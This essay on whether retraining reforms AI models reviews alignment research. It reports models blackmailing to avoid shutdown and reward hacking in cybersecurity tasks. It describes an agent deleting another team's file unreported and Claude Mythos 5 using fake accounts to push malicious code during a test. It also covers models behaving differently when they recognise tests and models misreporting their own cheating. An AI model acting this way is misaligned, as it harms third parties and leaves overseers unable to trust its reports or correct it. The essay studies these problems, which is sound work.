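Developers may get more lasting results if they explain the standard. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic had reported the year before. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

One remedy is to train a model on many similar dilemmas. According to a passage of Anthropic's text reproduced by MarketNews, this brought the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 close to zero. Sonnet 4.5 had learned to avoid the kind of wrongdoing covered by its training, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training.

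When Anthropic trained a model on good responses alone, its blackmail rate fell from 22 to 15 per cent, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*. The rate fell to 3 per cent when the same responses also included the ethical deliberation behind them.

The same summary reports a more telling result. Anthropic trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test scenarios. Because the dilemmas were the user's, the model had to apply the advice it had learned to give others to its own conduct. The treasurer does something similar when a friend asks how she would feel if the groundsman borrowed her car. The result also makes it less likely that deliberation helped only by giving the model more text to learn from.

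Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program had a model read texts explaining its intended values before it learned specific behaviours, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. The model then followed those values better in situations its training had not covered.

Current training can therefore teach lessons that transfer well beyond the examples, and including reasons helps. Whether the model accepts those reasons is harder to tell. It may have learned only that a certain kind of deliberation usually precedes a certain kind of answer, as a student can learn to write a good ethics essay without being moved by it. But writing the essay wouldn't normally change how the student treats his flatmates, whereas this training did change what the model did when its own interests seemed to be at stake.

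### Millière's charge of shallow alignment

Millière argues that the usual training gives models only shallow dispositions. Companies want their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict, as when someone claims that a dangerous request is urgent and serves a good cause. Millière thinks a model then follows whichever disposition the wording triggers most strongly. By contrast, a careful employee who gets an urgent request for confidential files can stop to consider what would happen if she refused and whether she could help in another way.

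He finds the training shallow in two respects. It leaves the model's harmful abilities in place and only makes them harder to reach, so a little further training can make them accessible again, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless. It also generalises only to similar requests. A model that has learned to refuse to give instructions for building a bomb will probably refuse to give them for a missile, but may not recognise the same danger in a very different setting.

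Millière tested DeepSeek's R1, one of the newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but it gave the harmful answer anyway. Written reasoning resembles the deliberation Millière wants, but he concludes that to really deliberate, a model has to detect a conflict between norms, weigh them in context, resolve the conflict on principle and then act on that resolution.

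If a model still has dangerous knowledge after retraining, that is not strong evidence that its standards are unchanged. A reformed burglar's standards can change even though he still knows how to force a window. Millière himself opposes erasing dangerous knowledge from models, partly because they need it to recognise dangerous requests. It is more worrying that so little training can bring the bad behaviour back.

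After Betley and colleagues trained a model on bad code, it also made hostile remarks about humanity. The change was for the worse, but it shows that training can affect a model's behaviour well beyond requests similar to the training examples, which is a problem for the second part of his charge.

The best reply is that developers have begun to do what Millière recommends. He discusses OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, in which a model learns to refer to written safety policies as it reasons and another model scores how well it does so. This training made OpenAI's o1 model better at refusing harmful requests, and it also refused fewer legitimate ones. Millière calls the method promising but notes that o1 still failed against 28 per cent of attacks in one test that used the most effective techniques. Anthropic's later experiments on teaching reasons support both his diagnosis and the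 hope that better training can reduce the problem.

Models have also become harder to manipulate. Gray Swan, a company that pays people to try to make AI models misbehave, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its November 2026 contest, attempts succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant. These attacks differ from those on o1, so the figures don't measure progress directly.

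A persistent attacker could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 0.3 per cent chance, someone who made 500 attempts would have about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

Millière is right that companies can't yet rule out misuse. But most people would consider a treasurer unusually steadfast if she gave in to only one in more than 300 attempts to manipulate her. Companies need a model to be much more reliable than a person has to be for us to say she has principles, because so many people can try to manipulate the same model.

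Another difficulty is that the usual tests measure only whether an answer is acceptable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on a distinction between moral performance (producing acceptable answers) and moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). It argues that agents built on language models still lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. Gogoshin made a similar distinction about people who respond well to blame.

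### Instructions, bad company and ordinary tasks

A hard task with an easy shortcut may be enough to put a model under pressure, even if nobody tries to trick it. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the work.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks each, under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated 33.0 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 8.5 per cent under the strictest instructions, which listed what the models must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one.

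Under the stricter instructions, the models also changed how they cheated, looking up fewer solutions online but searching the test's own infrastructure more. A model that understood why it should solve the problem itself would have avoided both. The models that switched seem to have treated the instruction as a list of banned methods, as a treasurer might respond to a new rule on cash loans by charging her petrol to the club instead.

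Seeing other agents cheat can also lead a model to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when agents can see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 per cent did so if the teammate's cheat had succeeded. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

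The effect also carried over to new problems. When Vaid gave agents a new problem with no record of anyone else's attempts, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen cheating succeed cheated again, while 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Some of these agents may have resembled the entitled treasurer. If a system accepts any work that passes the visible tests, and has just accepted a teammate's shortcut, an agent could think the shortcut is allowed. Agents that copied a rejected cheat don't have this excuse. McGeer expects disapproval to teach people what others require of them, but here seeing the cheat often influenced agents more than the disapproval attached to it did.

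The newest models do much better on more ordinary work. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In December 2026, the rate of cheating ranged from almost none to more than half of all runs.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
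| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of the failures. An agent that was supposed to free space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent did its job at the expense of someone who wasn't there to object, which is what the treasurer did to the junior member.

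These differences are too large to be due to chance, and they show that frequent cheating isn't inevitable. But a low rate of cheating over 25 scenarios doesn't show how a model would behave alongside a teammate that cheats, or on a much harder task. Current models keep to their standards far better under ordinary pressure than under unusual pressures like these.

### When the model thinks nobody is checking

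A low rate of cheating means less if the model can tell that it is in a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20 per cent of real cases but in only 1 per cent of cases it recognises as tests, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. Its developer would then observe misbehaviour in

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

of tests, and might conclude that the model was about seven times safer than it is. These figures are invented, but as with the treasurer's supervised payments, running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

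A dispute from 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether retraining has changed a model's standards or only its behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

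Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI examined them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about the reason. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated. Either would produce the same good results, so to tell them apart, researchers would need to know what the models would have done if they had believed the situation was real.

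A model may also wrongly believe it is in a simulation and do things it would refuse to do if it knew they affected real people, as an actor may fire a gun he thinks is a prop. Its conduct would then be poor evidence of its standards, but any harm it did would still be real.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* separates pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's conduct generally, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The knowing treasurer resembles this second kind, because she was honest until her car broke down. Anthropic also acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

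METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. But their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

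The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review. It made no redactions, and METR says that none of the conclusions changed. Their reasoning suggests that the low risk shouldn't be taken as a sign of good character. If the members feel safe with their treasurer mainly because she can't get into the large account, they don't yet know whether she is honest, and they will need a better reason to trust her before they give her access.

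Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on such tests (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Private scenarios like Gray Swan's help because developers can't train on them directly, but not if a model has learned to recognise tests in general. So nobody can yet say with confidence that current models behave the same when they think they are unobserved.

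### What models report about their own misconduct

In another set of cybersecurity tests, AISI looked for cheating by five leading models. It counted as cheating any step that went outside the task or broke an explicit rule, and used another model to search the records for these steps. All five models cheated without being prompted to. The true rates may be higher than AISI's figures, because that model may have missed some cases.

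The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the models were asked about their conduct afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. They may have been hiding what they recognised as cheating, or they may have thought they had done nothing wrong.

Their reasoning during the tests suggests that both happen. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then carried it out, like the knowing treasurer. Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable, like the entitled treasurer. If this reasoning reflects what drove the models, restating the rules would do little for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Mythos Preview would have to learn why its exceptions weren't justified. The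 reasoning may not reflect it fully, since Millière cites evidence that a model's written reasoning can differ from what determines its answer.

OpenAI has tried to train models to admit misbehaviour. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 answer a request, then write a separate report listing the instructions it should have followed and assessing whether it had followed each one. Another model scored the report only for honesty. This score didn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that had cheated could admit it without losing that reward.

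This removes the penalty people face for confessing honestly. In Kim and colleagues' first study, the accountant fared worse after admitting deliberate dishonesty than after denying it. OpenAI's model often confessed even before this training, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest. Across tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. Joglekar and colleagues think most of these failures to confess came from confusion rather than an intention to deceive.

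Asking about each instruction separately may help with a model that makes exceptions for itself. If it is asked whether it used the internet when the rules forbade it, it can answer accurately even if it thinks it had good reasons. Likewise, the entitled treasurer could admit that she had borrowed £600 long before she admitted that it was wrong.

Developers can therefore partly train models to report their misconduct accurately, and current models do so some of the time. But the training rewarded the model for describing its conduct, not for improving it. A treasurer who records every theft in the ledger and keeps stealing is much easier to supervise than one who hides her thefts, but she has not reformed.

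### What Anthropic asks of a model that errs

*Claude's constitution* describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, and Anthropic also uses it in training. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of it, with contributions from several Claude models. learntechmaury's *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes the passage on mistakes, in which Anthropic hopes that Claude will take responsibility for its mistakes and grow from them, as a morally mature person would.

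Anthropic adds that this kind of maturity doesn't require excessive anxiety or self-punishment. Smith asks more of a wrongdoer, since his categorical apology includes guilt in proportion to the wrong. The difference is reasonable while Anthropic is unsure whether Claude has feelings or interests of its own. A model that apologizes at length is also tiresome to work with, and may be less likely to find the fault.

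Claude can do some of what Anthropic asks within a single conversation. If it deletes the wrong file, it can say so, explain what the user has lost and help to recover it. Growth is harder because Claude can't retrain itself and, unless it saves a note, will begin the next conversation as it began the last. Most of the learning that Anthropic asks of Claude in its constitution depends on what Anthropic does with the evidence of its mistakes.

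Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or retrain it, even if Claude thinks they are mistaken. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it finds wrong. Askell and Carlsmith's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. The entitled treasurer is in the same position, because she can't discover that her standard is mistaken by consulting that same standard. She has a good reason to let other people check the accounts even while she is sure they will find nothing wrong.

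### Whether the reform would be the model's own

Retraining resembles the pill that troubled Clarke, since somebody else decides on the change and the model ends up with different attitudes. The model needn't have noticed that it did wrong, regretted it or resolved to do better. If it has no record of the incident, it can't connect its new conduct with what it did before. A developer who retrains the payments program in this way has made the club's money safer, but has only repaired the program, which hasn't reformed in the way a person can.

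But the matter isn't settled just because other people caused the change. Gogoshin points out that parents and teachers condition children too. The treasurer may owe her new standard to a friend's question and a letter from the boy. We still count the change as hers if she comes to see what was wrong and uses what she has learned to judge cases nobody has put to her.

It matters whether the change works through the agent's own judgment or bypasses it. Training on harmless examples to suppress a "toxic persona" seems to bypass it. Training on deliberation is closer to persuasion, because the model learns reasons that affect what it later does. But the developer chooses those reasons and adjusts the weights until the model responds to them, whereas a friend who argues with the treasurer has to accept that she may disagree and may even be right.

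If a retrained model says it accepts its new standard, the same training could have produced that acceptance. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge this by not treating Claude's agreement with the constitution as strong evidence that the constitution is right. Disagreement would be more informative, as when Railton's young vegetarians objected to their families' meals out of a concern for suffering that their families had encouraged. Similarly, we would have better evidence that a model was judging for itself if it used values from its training to find a fault in that training that its developers had missed but then recognised.

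The results on transfer are a good reason to think that some retraining changes more than a habit. But a model's standard can change without the model having reformed itself. The reform would be the model's own only if its recognition of a particular wrong explained at least part of the change, and none of these experiments was designed to show this. In each, a developer had already noticed the fault and decided what the model should learn instead.

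It is much easier to say that the people who run these systems have reformed. When AISI tested Mythos 5, it routinely gave models internet access in its cyber tests. It no longer does so, and its staff can explain why to the people the model affected.
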